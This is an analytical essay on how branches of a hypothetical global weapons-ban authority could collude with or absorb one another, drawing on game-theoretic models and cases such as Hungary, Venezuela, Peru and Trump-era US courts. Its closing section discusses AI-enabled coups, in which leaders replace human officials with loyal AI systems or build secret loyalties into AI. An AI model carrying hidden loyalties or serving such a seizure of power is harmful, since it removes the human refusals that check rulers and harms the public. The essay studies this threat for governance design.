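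*Political and Judicial Checks on Corruption* (Alt and Lassen, 2007) found less corruption in American states where different parties controlled the executive and the legislature, and in states that elected their supreme court judges instead of appointing them. The difference between elected and appointed courts was larger when one party controlled both of the other branches. These are correlations, and states with divided governments may differ in other ways, such as having more competitive elections. Still, they suggest that a court can partly make up for a compliant legislature if it answers to someone outside the other two branches, as elected state judges answer to voters. A global tribunal might not have voters to answer to.

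The legal scholar Gregory Elinson objects that this account treats each party as a single actor. His *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers* (2023) argues that partisanship is a product of rules and procedures, which can help a party's members unite or act independently. For example, party leaders who control a chamber's agenda can keep a divisive bill from reaching a vote. An earlier draft, *The Merits of Faction*, concludes that knowing whether a government is unified or divided is not enough to predict how its branches will behave.

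Divisions within a party can weaken a president's allies or opponents in Congress. In 2017 Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress but failed to repeal Barack Obama's health-care law because they could not agree on a replacement. In 2019 disagreements among House Democrats delayed the impeachment inquiry into Donald Trump for months and narrowed the charges.

Elinson's point matters most where a president needs Congress to pass something. An executive that can act without new legislation has less to fear from a divided legislature, which may not agree to stop it. A global operations arm would usually be in this position because it would already have its sensors, its drones and a standing order to use them. A divided assembly could refuse to widen the arm's mandate but might never have enough votes to punish a breach.

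A bloc of countries, a circle of officials who share a view of the threat, or any other group with members in every branch could act as a party within the authority. Levinson and Pildes suggest giving the minority party stronger tools of oversight when one party controls the whole government. In the authority, a quarter of the assembly might have the right to open the arm's files, even if the majority objected. This would help only if the ruling group could not also choose the members who make up that quarter.

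### Few members, long tenure, shared recruitment and secrecy

Dividing monitoring among regulators can make bribery harder. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) assume that regulators will collude with a firm if it pays them to. To prevent this, a government has to make honesty at least as profitable as the bribe, so the smaller the bribe, the less the government has to pay for honest inspection.

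Suppose a factory owner with illegal goods in two buildings would pay up to 10 to hide them, while an owner with illegal goods in only one would pay up to 4. An inspector who sees both buildings can demand 10 from the first owner. If each building has its own inspector, one who finds illegal goods doesn't know what the other has found, and can ask for only 4 and be sure the owner will accept. The authority can then keep both inspectors honest with rewards of just over 4 each, about 8 in total, instead of more than 10 for a single inspector. The benefit disappears if the inspectors share what they find. Laffont and Martimort also limit their result to "safe" offers, which the firm would accept whatever it has to hide. An inspector willing to risk a refusal could ask for more.

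Members of two branches who trade favours also cannot rely on a court to enforce their bargain. Each keeps it only in the hope of future favours, and long tenure makes those favours more valuable. Suppose a judge and a commander cover for each other, and each gains 3 a year from being covered and loses 2 a year by covering for the other. Either could cheat by accepting cover without giving it, which would gain 3 once and end the arrangement. They are better off keeping the bargain if they value each year at least two thirds as much as the year before. At four fifths, as in the first example, they collude. If there is also a one in four chance each year that a stranger replaces one of them, they value each year only three fifths as much as the year before, and the bargain collapses.

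Rotation also has drawbacks. The same one in four chance of losing office would make the single ruler in the first example less patient, which would double the rents that voters have to tolerate from 20 to 40 a year. Short terms also weaken the independence that Madison expected permanent posts to give judges. Long, nonrenewable terms that end at different times in different branches would be a compromise.

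A secret deal is easier to keep in a small branch. If each participant has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing the deal in a given year, a deal among three judges on a tribunal of five has an 86 per cent chance of staying secret that year, compared with 7 per cent for a deal among 51 members of an assembly of 101. But each member of a large assembly has less to gain from defending the institution, as Levinson observed of Congress.

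Branches that recruit from the same group can collude without striking a bargain, as with the judge who comes from the rich minority. A tribunal of former inspectors might excuse the inspectors without being asked, and branches that ran on copies of one AI system would be an extreme case. Appointment rules matter for the same reason. Persson and colleagues warn that parliamentary democracies have to design the rules for appointing a government to prevent collusion. If the operations arm nominated the judges, or if one military academy trained the leaders of every branch, the same group could run every branch while the authority still met the formal rules of separation.

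Secrecy can hinder collusion or hide it, depending on who lacks the information. Two inspectors who cannot see each other's findings have trouble setting a bribe. But if the whole authority works in secret, the countries that pay for it cannot see what its officials take. Persson and colleagues count the information that rival branches reveal as one of the main benefits of separation. The authority would gain this benefit only if an assembly that caught the arm lying were free to publish what it knew, even when the arm said that publication would help someone build the weapon.

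## How does one branch absorb the others?

One branch can take the others' powers for itself rather than collude with them and share the proceeds. In recent decades, that branch has usually been an elected executive. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, calls this "executive aggrandizement", in which the executive weakens the checks on its power one by one, using legal means such as referendums, new laws and friendly courts. A coup is faster and illegal. In an ordinary coup, soldiers or other insiders remove the executive, while in what Bermeo calls an executive coup, an elected leader suspends the constitution.

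Turkey is one of her examples of aggrandizement, and elected politicians or voters approved every step of it. In 2010 Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government won a referendum that let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister power over the council and inspectors that oversee judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts.

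A branch that absorbs the others slowly is harder to resist. In Weingast's game, two groups resist together only if both recognize that the ruler has crossed a line. That is easy to see when the ruler suspends the constitution, and harder when the change is a new rule about judicial inspectors. Bermeo adds that the people most likely to object, such as judges and journalists, are easy to dismiss as special interests. If the operations arm of the weapons-ban authority abolished the tribunal, every member country would notice. Few might object if it persuaded the assembly to shorten the deadline for appeals and, a year later, to let inspectors give evidence in secret.

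### The executive's advantages

An executive can order its staff to act today, while a legislature must first assemble a majority and a court must wait for someone to bring a case. By the time either responds, the factory has closed or the money has gone, and they must decide whether to undo the action instead of whether to allow it. In 2025 President Donald Trump signed 225 executive orders while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters, according to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the annual report of V-Dem, a research project that scores countries' democracy from experts' ratings. These counts show which branch was taking the lead, but they don't measure importance, since one law can do more than a hundred orders.

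The executive's staff also know things that the other branches do not. Bolton and Thrower, in *Checks in the Balance*, argue that legislatures lose to executives unless they have resources and policymaking powers of their own. The weapons-ban assembly would be weak if everything it knew about a raid came from the people who carried it out. It would need its own analysts, with direct access to the sensors, and a rule barring the enforcement arm from firing them.

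### Why a court keeps giving ground

Even a well-informed court with secure judges may concede more and more. Howell, Shepsle and Wolton (2020), in *Executive Absolutism*, model an executive that can claim more authority each year and a court that can refuse. Authority over an area of policy runs from 0 to 1. If the court upholds a claim, the new level becomes a permanent precedent. If it refuses, authority stays at the old level for good. The executive always wants more. The court has a constitutional ideal, κ, but wants the executive to have more authority in a war or disaster, and less in unusually quiet times. Its loss in any year is

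(y − κ − θ)²,

where y is the authority in use and θ is how far that year's circumstances shift what the court wants. On average θ is zero.

To see why the tribunal gives way, suppose it thinks the operations arm should have authority of 0.3, which is what the arm has. The tribunal values each year four fifths as much as the year before. In a calm year, the arm asks for 0.31. If the tribunal agrees, it loses 0.0001 this year and the same in an average later year, for a discounted total of 0.0005. If it refuses, the arm is held to 0.3 in every future emergency. In an extreme emergency, with θ at 6, the tribunal would gain 5.95 by granting full authority, even after subtracting the later losses from that precedent. If the chance of such an emergency next year is 1 per cent, keeping the option open is worth about 0.048, nearly a hundred times the loss from agreeing. The tribunal therefore agrees,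 perhaps intending to refuse next time, but it faces much the same choice when the next small claim arrives.

The court grants full authority at once if

θ ≥ [(1 + a)/2 − κ] / (1 − β),

where a is the authority the executive already has and β is the value the court places on next year relative to this one. In the example, the threshold is 1.75. Howell and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium of their basic model, the executive eventually gets everything. The court only affects how long this takes.

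The proof depends on strong assumptions. The worst emergencies must be very severe; otherwise the executive may stop short of full authority. Courts must never reverse a precedent, though real courts sometimes do. Howell and colleagues also try a softer rule, under which a refusal rules out only claims as large as the one refused. Each year there is still some claim the court would accept, but they can no longer prove that the executive always ends up with full authority. Elections restrain the executive only if incumbents are likely enough to lose that they fear handing the new powers to an opponent.

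An authority created to prevent catastrophic weapons would come close to the severe case, since its tribunal would always have to consider an emergency that could kill millions. But the ratchet works only if each concession is permanent. A tribunal that could grant extra powers for one year, without affecting the next year's claim to them, would have no reason to defer in calm times.

### Peru, Venezuela and Hungary

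Executives can also change who sits on the court. They usually start with appointments, then alter the court's size or jurisdiction, acquire power to rule by decree and loosen the limits on their own terms. Three leaders took most of these steps, though not always in that order:

| Step | Peru | Venezuela | Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 1992: president dismisses senior judges | 1999: new assembly starts dismissing judges | 2010: ruling party gains control of nominations to the Constitutional Court |
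| Court's size or jurisdiction | 1997: removal of three judges leaves the constitutional court unable to strike down laws | 2004: Supreme Tribunal grows from 20 judges to 32 | 2010–11: Constitutional Court loses most tax and budget cases and grows from 11 judges to 15 |
| Decree powers | 1992: president rules by decree until a new congress meets | 2000, 2007 and 2010: legislature lets the president make laws | From 2020: emergency decrees |
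| Term limits | 1993: new constitution allows immediate re-election | 2009: referendum abolishes the limit | No limit to remove |

Alberto Fujimori's party held a minority of seats in Peru's legislature, and on 5 April 1992 he closed Congress with the army's support. Bermeo classes this as an executive coup. Foreign governments suspended aid and pressed for elections, and by the end of the year Peru had a new congress with a majority that supported him, so he could act through legislation. When three constitutional judges ruled that he could not seek a third term, Congress dismissed them.

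Hugo Chávez became president of Venezuela in February 1999, when his opponents dominated Congress. He bypassed Congress by asking voters to approve an assembly to write a new constitution. The existing constitution did not provide for one, but the Supreme Court allowed the vote. Chávez's allies won more than 90 percent of the seats, and in August the assembly gave itself the power to dismiss judges. The Supreme Court accepted this too. Its president, Cecilia Sosa, resigned, saying that the court had committed suicide to avoid assassination. The assembly replaced the court before the end of the year.

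In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53 per cent of the vote in April 2010 and two thirds of the seats, which gave him control of the legislature and enough votes to amend the constitution. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) recounts that in 2011 Fidesz cut the retirement age for judges to 62 in order to force out senior ones. The European Union's Court of Justice found the change unlawful in 2012. In 2013 Fidesz lifted the age limit for the Constitutional Court so that five judges it preferred could stay.

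Haggard (2021), in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, drew on sixteen cases and identified three main causes of backsliding: polarization, control of the legislature, and the gradual pace of the abuses. If the assembly could change the tribunal's size and jurisdiction, a commander of the operations arm would therefore gain most by winning over the assembly. The authority could prevent an ordinary majority from changing those rules. Hungary's two-thirds requirement offered little protection once a single party could meet it, so a safer rule might require a majority within each of several blocs of countries.

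### Can captured branches recover?

Nord and colleagues counted 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic at the end of 2025 and 18 that were becoming more democratic. Of the 44, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those were no longer democracies. These figures include military coups and rest on experts' judgement, so they are only a rough guide to how often executives absorb other branches. Legislatures' constraints on the executive, a narrower measure, weakened in 21 countries between 2015 and 2025 and strengthened in four.

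Declining democracies recover fairly often, but usually late. Of the declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023, 46 per cent reversed after democracy had broken down, according to the V-Dem Institute. Only 11 per cent stopped before that point, according to Capacity4dev's *U-turns*, a summary of the same research. *Democracy in Trouble* compares democracies that survived executive aggrandizement with similar ones that did not. In the survivors, the leader lost office because of serious mistakes, including major policy blunders. A global enforcement authority could hardly rely on its commander to make such mistakes, and even if he did, someone would still need the power to remove him.

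Bermeo argued that power can be regained as long as some electoral competition remains. One of her examples was Venezuela, where the opposition had just won two thirds of the legislature in December 2015. Weeks later, the outgoing legislature filled 13 seats on the Supreme Tribunal, which then blocked most of what the new legislature did. Winning back the legislature did little good while the other branches remained captured. In 2025 Venezuela had one of the lowest democracy scores in the world, according to Nord and colleagues.

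Hungary's opposition had more success. In April 2026 Péter Magyar's party won an election with a majority large enough to amend the constitution, as OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) reports. A first amendment, in June, limited prime ministers to eight years in office, including past service, which bars Orbán from returning. The president, Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz's majority had elected in 2024, refused to resign. The Constitutional Court could have impeached him, but the government also wanted to remove the court's head, Péter Polt. It instead proposed an amendment to end Sulyok's term and make constitutional judges retire at 70, Polt's age.

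Sulyok signed the amendment and left office in July. He said he respected the letter of the law and had no choice, according to The Irish Times' *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026). Fidesz had itself made resistance harder in 2013 by barring the Constitutional Court from reviewing the content of amendments.

Human Rights Watch objected that the public had only five days to comment, and compared the new retirement age to the one Fidesz had used against judges in 2011. *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (Jaraczewski, 2026) called the removals perilous but necessary. *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?* (Hanson, 2026) reported that by September many Hungarians broadly supported the reversal, although analysts warned of a backlash. The new government has shown that it can replace the people who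 ran captured bodies. The independence of those bodies will depend on how it chooses the successors, and on whether they ever rule against it.

Poland's experience suggests that the size of the majority matters. A coalition under Donald Tusk defeated the ruling party in 2023 but lacked the votes to amend the constitution or override presidential vetoes. Nord and colleagues found that parts of the previous government's legacy were hard to undo, and that Poland was still less democratic in 2025 than in 2015.

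All these recoveries began with an election that the executive lost. In a global authority, the nearest equivalent would be member countries replacing their representatives in the assembly. That would help only if the assembly could still dismiss the commander and the commander obeyed.

### Spending and tariffs in the United States

The US Constitution gives Congress control of spending. During 2025 the Trump administration repeatedly cancelled or redirected money that Congress had approved. In late August it asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid, so close to the end of the budget year that much of the money would lapse before Congress had to answer. In September the Supreme Court let the administration withhold about $4 billion while a lawsuit continued. The deadline then passed without a final ruling that the executive had the power to withhold the money.

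In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that an emergency-powers law did not authorize the sweeping tariffs Trump had imposed. He then announced a new 10 per cent global tariff under a different law. In March, Nord and colleagues wrote that this in effect circumvented the court. The new tariff also relied on power that Congress had delegated, so the ruling did restrict the president to what another statute allowed.

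On V-Dem's scale from 0 to 1, legislative constraints on the US executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025, while judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. Levinson and Pildes would expect this pattern, because the president's party controlled Congress. An executive can also lose in court and keep much of its policy without defying a court order, as the tariff case shows. If the tribunal ruled that the operations arm could not close a plant under its inspection powers, the arm might close it the next day under a safety rule. A ruling against the arm would achieve more if the arm held fewer overlapping powers.

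### Does politics restrain the executive instead?

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *The Executive Unbound* (2011) that Madison's system of separated powers had already stopped working in the United States. Congress cannot foresee crises, so it gives presidents broad powers in advance and reacts too late to control how they use them. Courts get involved even later and usually defer to the president. But Posner and Vermeule thought presidents were still substantially restrained by elections and the need for public support. A distrusted president gets less done, so presidents have a reason to limit themselves, for example by appointing members of the other party or letting an independent investigator examine their conduct. Posner and Vermeule also thought the fear of dictatorship was exaggerated, since wealthy democracies rarely collapse.

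Their account of Congress fits the events of 2025 well. Their confidence in politics is less convincing, because executives who escape formal checks often then weaken the political ones. Among the 44 countries becoming more autocratic, Nord and colleagues found growing media censorship in 32 and less independent election authorities in 25. Voters can punish a president only if they can learn what he did and their votes are counted honestly. Courts and legislatures help protect both conditions. V-Dem's 2025 scores showed no deterioration in American elections, but they reflected the 2024 vote.

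An unelected commander might still accept outside audits to earn the trust of the countries that supplied inspectors and the factory owners whose honest disclosures the commander relied on. But the commander would need their trust less if machines replaced the inspectors or the arm acquired its own income. In Kuwait, voters chose the National Assembly but not the emir, who also had oil revenue. In 2024 he dissolved the assembly and suspended it indefinitely. One monarchy is weak evidence, but an authority with its own money and a commander nobody could remove would resemble Kuwait more than the United States.

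### Legislatures and courts that overreach

Madison expected the legislature to absorb the other branches, and Peru's recent history is closer to what he feared than to Fujimori's example. Between 2021 and March 2026 Peru had seven presidents, only one of whom voters had directly elected to the post. Some scholars describe the country's decline as legislative authoritarianism (Nord et al.). Courts can also overreach. In August 2024 Thailand's Constitutional Court dissolved the party that had won the previous year's election and removed the prime minister, and in 2025 it removed another prime minister.

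In the weapons-ban authority, the assembly could dismiss one commander after another until it found one willing to leave its members' laboratories alone. The tribunal could reinterpret the mandate to cover whatever its judges thought dangerous. Requiring the tribunal's consent to dismiss a commander would make the first abuse harder, but it would also help a commander who had won over the tribunal stay in office.

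## Can an internal court bind the body that holds all the force?

A rule that the commander needs the tribunal's consent matters only if the commander obeys the tribunal. The tribunal's judges and clerks have no force of their own, because the operations arm controls the drones and inspectors. According to an old argument in political philosophy, a court in this position cannot bind the body that holds the force, and the idea of binding it makes no sense.

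### Can law limit a sovereign?

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes denied that a sovereign could be subject to law. Since the law belongs to the sovereign, he wrote, a sovereign subject to it would be subject only to himself, "which is not subjection but freedom from the laws" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He also thought the powers of government were inseparable, and he blamed the English Civil War, which had just ended, first on the opinion that the king, the Lords and the Commons shared them.

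The English jurist John Austin built a theory of law on a similar idea. In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), he argued that a law is a general command, and that a command is a wish expressed by someone able and willing to harm those who disobey. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Austin*, his sovereign is a person or body that most of the population habitually obeys and that habitually obeys nobody else. Anyone who habitually obeyed a court would therefore not be sovereign. If everyone in the weapons-ban authority ultimately obeyed the commander, Austin would have to treat the tribunal's rulings against the commander as advice.

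However, Austin wrote that the smallest chance of the smallest harm is enough to create a legal duty. The tribunal could meet this test without an army if it had some chance of making the commander worse off, for example by persuading half the inspectors to stay at home. Austin could reply that the commander would then share sovereignty with the tribunal and the inspectors. He described the British sovereign similarly, as a combination of the king, the House of Lords and everyone who elected the House of Commons. But this reply gives up most of the original claim, because law can limit each part of a combination.

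Austin said that in countries with written constitutions, the people were sovereign and the law limited only their government. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart objected that the people would then be commanding themselves, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutionalism*. A global authority without voters could not use Austin's answer anyway.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* calls Hart's criticisms of Austin the most influential. EBSCO's *The Concept of Law by H. L. A. Hart* summarizes one of them: habits of obedience cannot explain why law continues when one ruler succeeds another. Nobody has a habit of obeying a new commander on the first day. The inspectors follow the new commander's orders because a rule determines who the commander is. The same set of rules can make an order to close a factory valid only after a hearing. A commander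 who discards the hearing requirement gives the inspectors reason to ask why they should respect the rule that put the commander in charge.

Hart showed that legal limits on the highest officials are coherent, but such limits can still fail. In Austin's defence, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a president who ignores statutes, treaties and the constitution while the public and other officials lack the will or the means to object.

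The strength of legal limits also depends on who interprets them. Bishop Hoadly told the English king in a sermon of 1717 that whoever has final authority to interpret the laws is the true lawgiver. But a body that judges its own limits can still show restraint. New Zealand's courts may not strike down legislation, which leaves parliament to judge its own limits, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, parliaments of this type usually act responsibly. New Zealand's legislators face voters, however, and an operations arm that judged its own limits would not have that reason to be careful.

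In Federalist 78, Alexander Hamilton conceded that courts have "neither FORCE nor WILL, but merely judgment", and need the executive's help even to carry out their judgments. He meant to reassure readers that such a weak branch could hardly threaten anyone's liberty. This weakness also means a court can bind an executive only if other people give the executive a reason to comply.

### Undivided power as a prize

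Hobbes wanted to prevent civil war by putting all power in one place. Li, Roland and Xie (2023) argue in *Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers* that concentrating power can cause civil war, because people will fight for a position that lets them persecute everyone else.

The model has a king and a council. In each round, any member may fight the king for the throne. The winner may then expel other members and take their property, unless enough members vote against it. Members vote against this only when they are among those he would expel, so if it takes three votes to block the king, he can always take the property of two.

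An example with a king and four members, each with property that yields 1 a round, shows why this leads to war. Everyone has the same chance of winning a fight, and fighting destroys the fighters' property. The king keeps half the value of whatever he takes, and everyone values each round nine tenths as much as the one before. If all the others fight, a member who joins them can expect about 2.4 in total. A member who stays out has an even chance of becoming one of the two victims and can expect only 1.6. So everyone fights, round after round. If each member had a personal veto over persecution, the throne would be worth nothing, so nobody would fight for it, and each member's property would be worth 10.

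Personal vetoes would ruin a weapons ban, because the owner of every illegal laboratory would use one. Li and colleagues find that a court can replace the vetoes under certain conditions. They assume that each act of persecution also damages the income of everyone else in the elite, including the judges, so the king has to pay judges for their votes. The court keeps the peace among people who care enough about the future if

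κ ≤ (J − w − b + 1)c.

Here J is the number of judges, w is the number of judges who may later join the king's council, and b is the number of votes needed to block the king. κ is the share of a victim's wealth that the king can keep, and c is the share of every other person's income that one act of persecution destroys.

Suppose the king needs the support of five of nine judges to take a victim's wealth. He can keep 50 per cent of it, and each judge would lose 15 per cent of his or her own. He does not have to compensate judges who expect to join the council, because they hope to win the throne later and care less about their present income. If there is one such judge, he has to compensate four others, which costs 60 per cent of the victim's wealth and leaves him with a loss. If there are three, he has to compensate only two others, which costs 30 per cent and leaves him with a profit. This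 result supports a lifetime ban on tribunal judges joining the operations arm, even for judges who would never try to please it.

In this model the king's rivals sit on his council, so an authority with no outside enemies would face the same danger. But the court's protection fails once a fight has broken the ties among the elite, because persecution then no longer harms the judges and they approve all of it. The model also assumes that the king accepts a vote that goes against him. To explain why he would, Li and colleagues point to earlier work, including Roger Myerson's, in which breaking a publicly known rule signals others to rebel together.

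### Why a ruler might want a court that can depose him

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, starts with a leader who needs supporters to win power. His "court" is a gathering of these supporters, like the court of a medieval prince, and has no professional judges. The leader promises to reward his supporters after the victory, but once he has won, he would rather keep the money. The supporters foresee this, so they will not fight for him unless something will force him to pay.

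In Myerson's numerical example, ruling an island brings in 90 a year. Challengers arrive about once every five years, and each battle costs a captain 5. If the leader and his rivals each have 30 captains, each side has an even chance of winning, and a captain will fight only if promised at least 2.5 a year. The promises to all 30 captains total at least 75 a year, leaving the leader at most 15.

Power on these terms is worth 100 to the leader, after discounting future income at 5 per cent a year and allowing for the risk of defeat. If he stops paying the captains, he keeps the whole 90 a year until the next challenger defeats him, which is worth 360. His promise to pay is therefore not credible if the captains can only respond by refusing to fight next time.

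Now suppose that the captains meet regularly, that all of them hear when the leader cheats one of them, and that they can replace him at once. Cheating is then worth nothing to him, so he pays them and keeps the 100. This threat makes him better off, because captains would not join a leader they could not depose, and he could not win without them. With them, he has an even chance before the first battle of winning something worth 100.

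If the captains cannot talk to one another, the leader can cheat them one at a time. In the example, such a leader could not recruit anyone against rivals with more than about 12 captains. The limit rises to about 16 if the captains can talk but must wait for the next challenger, and to about 38 if they can depose the leader immediately.

Myerson suggests that a leader may obey a written constitution for the same reason. If he has always promised to respect it, his supporters may take a breach as a sign that he will cheat them next. But he can keep their trust while mistreating people they regard as outsiders. The owner of the vaccine plant would be safe only if the commander's staff saw defiance of the tribunal as a threat to themselves.

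The model also depends on challengers from outside. At even odds, captains who must wait for the next challenger can secure less than

λ / [2(δ + λ)]

of the revenue, where λ is the yearly rate of challenges and δ is the discount rate. That is 40 per cent if a challenger comes every five years and about 8 per cent if one comes every century. If none ever comes, they can secure nothing. Captains who can depose the leader at once do not have to wait, but they still need someone to put in his place. In a global authority this would have to be an insider, such as a deputy commander, and an insecure commander would avoid appointing a deputy whom others might follow.

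Myerson treats Stalin and Ivan the Terrible as exceptions, tyrants who terrorized their own courts and spread so much suspicion that their supporters could not act together. He expects such regimes to be weak when challenged, but a global authority run this way might never face a challenge.

### When officials hold back

In Dragu and Polborn's model, officials can also restrain a ruler without deposing him if they hold back on carrying out illegal orders when they expect their colleagues to do the same. Their worked example shows how much this restraint depends on those expectations.

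With zealous officials, the ruler loses only 0.124 in effort by breaking the law, so he will obey a legal limit of 2.9 but ignore one of 2.8. With reluctant officials, he loses 1.408, so he will obey any limit down to about 1.6. About nine tenths of the restraint comes from what the officials expect of one another.

A tribunal's ruling could change those expectations in a day, but only if it were public, at least inside the operations arm. Every inspector would then learn that an order was illegal and know that the others had too. The ruling would give the ruler's own staff the kind of public signal that the two groups need in Weingast's game.

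Officials may also tolerate small breaches. Suppose the law allows policies up to 1.8, and officials work hard on policies up to 2 but hold back beyond that. The ruler then does best by choosing exactly 2. Dragu and Polborn expect rulers to protect themselves in other ways, such as keeping illegal policies secret, appointing relatives and others who would fall with the regime, or putting vague emergency clauses in the constitution so that fewer of their orders look illegal. Officials who already face the maximum punishment have nothing more to fear from the law, and may do anything to keep the ruler in power.

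The uprisings of 2011 fit the model. Rulers lost power in Tunisia and Egypt, where soldiers did not use force against the crowds, and kept it in Bahrain and Syria, where soldiers did. However, these soldiers were responding to crowds in the street, and a court order is a much less conspicuous signal.

### American presidents and court orders

In May 1861, weeks into the American Civil War, soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Maryland militia officer whom the army suspected of burning railway bridges. Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the general holding Merryman to bring him to court. The general refused, because President Abraham Lincoln had authorized the army to hold suspects without a hearing. Taney sent a marshal to arrest the general for contempt, but the guards at Fort McHenry would not let the marshal in. Taney excused the marshal from trying again, because the soldiers would have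 outmatched any group of citizens he gathered to help. Lincoln continued the detentions, and in 1863 Congress passed a law allowing them.

Taney commanded less force than Lincoln, but every American court commands less force than the president. He also lacked allies in the army, where officers could expect one another to obey the president, and among Lincoln's supporters, who wanted Lincoln to win the war.

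Harry Truman obeyed the Supreme Court in 1952. He had ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. On 2 June the Court ruled six to three that he had no power to do so. Truman returned the mills that day, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks. The country was at war in both cases, but Truman was unpopular, Congress had not approved the seizure, and the steel companies' executives were still running the mills for him.

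Richard Nixon's case shows how refusal by officials can both work and fail. In October 1973 he ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor who was demanding tapes of White House conversations. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left office. The next in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. The refusals did not stop Nixon, because he needed only one willing person, but the public reaction then forced him to accept a new prosecutor.

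On 24 July 1974 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Nixon had to hand over the tapes. He announced the same day that he would comply. One tape showed that he had tried to use the CIA to obstruct the investigation. Leading Republicans told him he had lost most of his support in the Senate, which could remove him from office, and he resigned in August. Like Myerson's captains, the senators were the president's own allies and could depose him, and as politicians they also had to think about the next election.

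The record of compliance with court rulings since January 2025 is more mixed. The Washington Post counted 165 lawsuits in which judges had ruled against the Trump administration by mid-July 2025. In 57 of them, about a third, judges or opposing parties accused officials of defying the ruling or frustrating the court's oversight. In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, listed 96 court orders, across 74 cases, that the immigration enforcement agency ICE had violated since the start of that month.

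The first count includes accusations that no court had upheld, and the second covers one state during a large immigration operation, so neither gives a rate of disobedience for the whole government. But they do show that an executive can disobey courts without openly rejecting their authority. It can miss deadlines, read an order narrowly, or move a detainee before the judge finds out.

Schiltz did get one detainee released by ordering the acting head of ICE to appear in person and explain why he should not be held in contempt. After the release, Schiltz cancelled the hearing. This fits Dragu and Polborn's emphasis on penalties that fall on individual officials. But the order took up a chief judge's time over one detainee, and he had 74 cases on his list.

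A global tribunal would face the same problem of scale. The enforcement authority might obey it in the one case that every member country was watching and ignore its orders in hundreds of small cases about inspection dates and confiscated machines. American judges learn of violations from detainees' lawyers, and newspapers add up the totals. The tribunal would need to keep its own register of every order and send its own staff to factories to check whether the inspectors had complied.

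### A court inside a world body

The closest existing parallel is the relation between the International Court of Justice and the United Nations Security Council, which can order sanctions or military force. The UN Charter does not say whether the Court may overturn the Council's decisions.

In July 1970, the UN Security Council asked the International Court of Justice for its opinion on South Africa's occupation of Namibia. South Africa argued that the UN resolutions against it were invalid, which raised the question of whether the Court could review them. In its opinion of June 1971, the Court wrote that it "does not possess powers of judicial review or appeal" over UN bodies. It examined South Africa's objections anyway, rejected them and declared the occupation illegal. By examining the objections, the Court left itself some room to find fault with a resolution in a later case. South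 Africa ignored the opinion, and Namibia became independent only in 1990.

Britain and the United States wanted Libya to hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988. Libya argued that an aviation treaty let it try them itself, and in March 1992 it asked the International Court of Justice to stop the two countries from pressuring it. Three days after the hearings ended, the Security Council made the demands binding and ordered sanctions. The Court refused Libya's request by eleven votes to five, because a state's duty to obey the Council appeared to override its rights under the treaty. In 1998, over British and American objections, the Court decided that it could hear the full case. The parties withdrew the case in 2003, before the Court had ruled on whether the Council's powers had limits.

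Britain and the United States were parties to the case and also permanent members of the Council, and they helped change the law between the hearing and the decision. The operations arm of the weapons-ban authority could do the same with a friendly assembly's help. The founding rules could prevent this by stating that the tribunal may annul the arm's orders and that new rules don't apply to cases the tribunal has already begun to hear.

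The Court also depends on the body it might review. A state that wins a case can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, but any permanent member can veto enforcement, as the United States did in 1986 after Nicaragua won a case against it. The Council, however, has no army of its own and needs states to carry out its decisions. A single stabilizing authority would have its own forces, so its tribunal would start from a weaker position than the Court's.

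### Machines that cannot refuse

The captains in Myerson and the officials in Dragu and Polborn both have power because the ruler needs people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this need. Even dictators have always relied on others to fight and administer for them, and those people have sometimes refused. A leader could replace them with AI systems loyal only to the leader. The paper also warns that someone could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve the whole institution.

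Dragu and Polborn do not discuss automation, but their example shows how much it could change. With a legal limit of 1.8 and reluctant officials, the ruler scores 0.8 by obeying the law and 0.592 by breaking it. Machines that put full effort into every order would raise the score for breaking the law to 2, and the ruler would obey no limit that he disliked. Even if machines did only 15 per cent of the work at full effort and officials held back on the rest as before, breaking the law would score slightly more than obeying it. The exact share depends on the example's made-up numbers, but the check that reluctant officials provide could disappear while people still did most of the work.

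Automation would weaken Myerson's mechanism too. He notes that a leader who could always recruit new supporters freely would have no reason to pay the old ones. A commander who can order another thousand drones is in that position. The commander would still depend on the people who repair the machines, make their chips and write their software, who might become the new captains. But they would be few, and the commander could watch them closely.

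One proposed remedy is for developers to design AI agents that refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for order them (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, *Law-Following AI*, 2025). One of the authority's drones, for example, would refuse to disable a factory that the tribunal had protected. Such systems might be more dependable than officials, because they would have no careers or families for the commander to threaten and would not need to wait and see whether others refused. Had such a system been third in line in Nixon's case, it would have refused as well.

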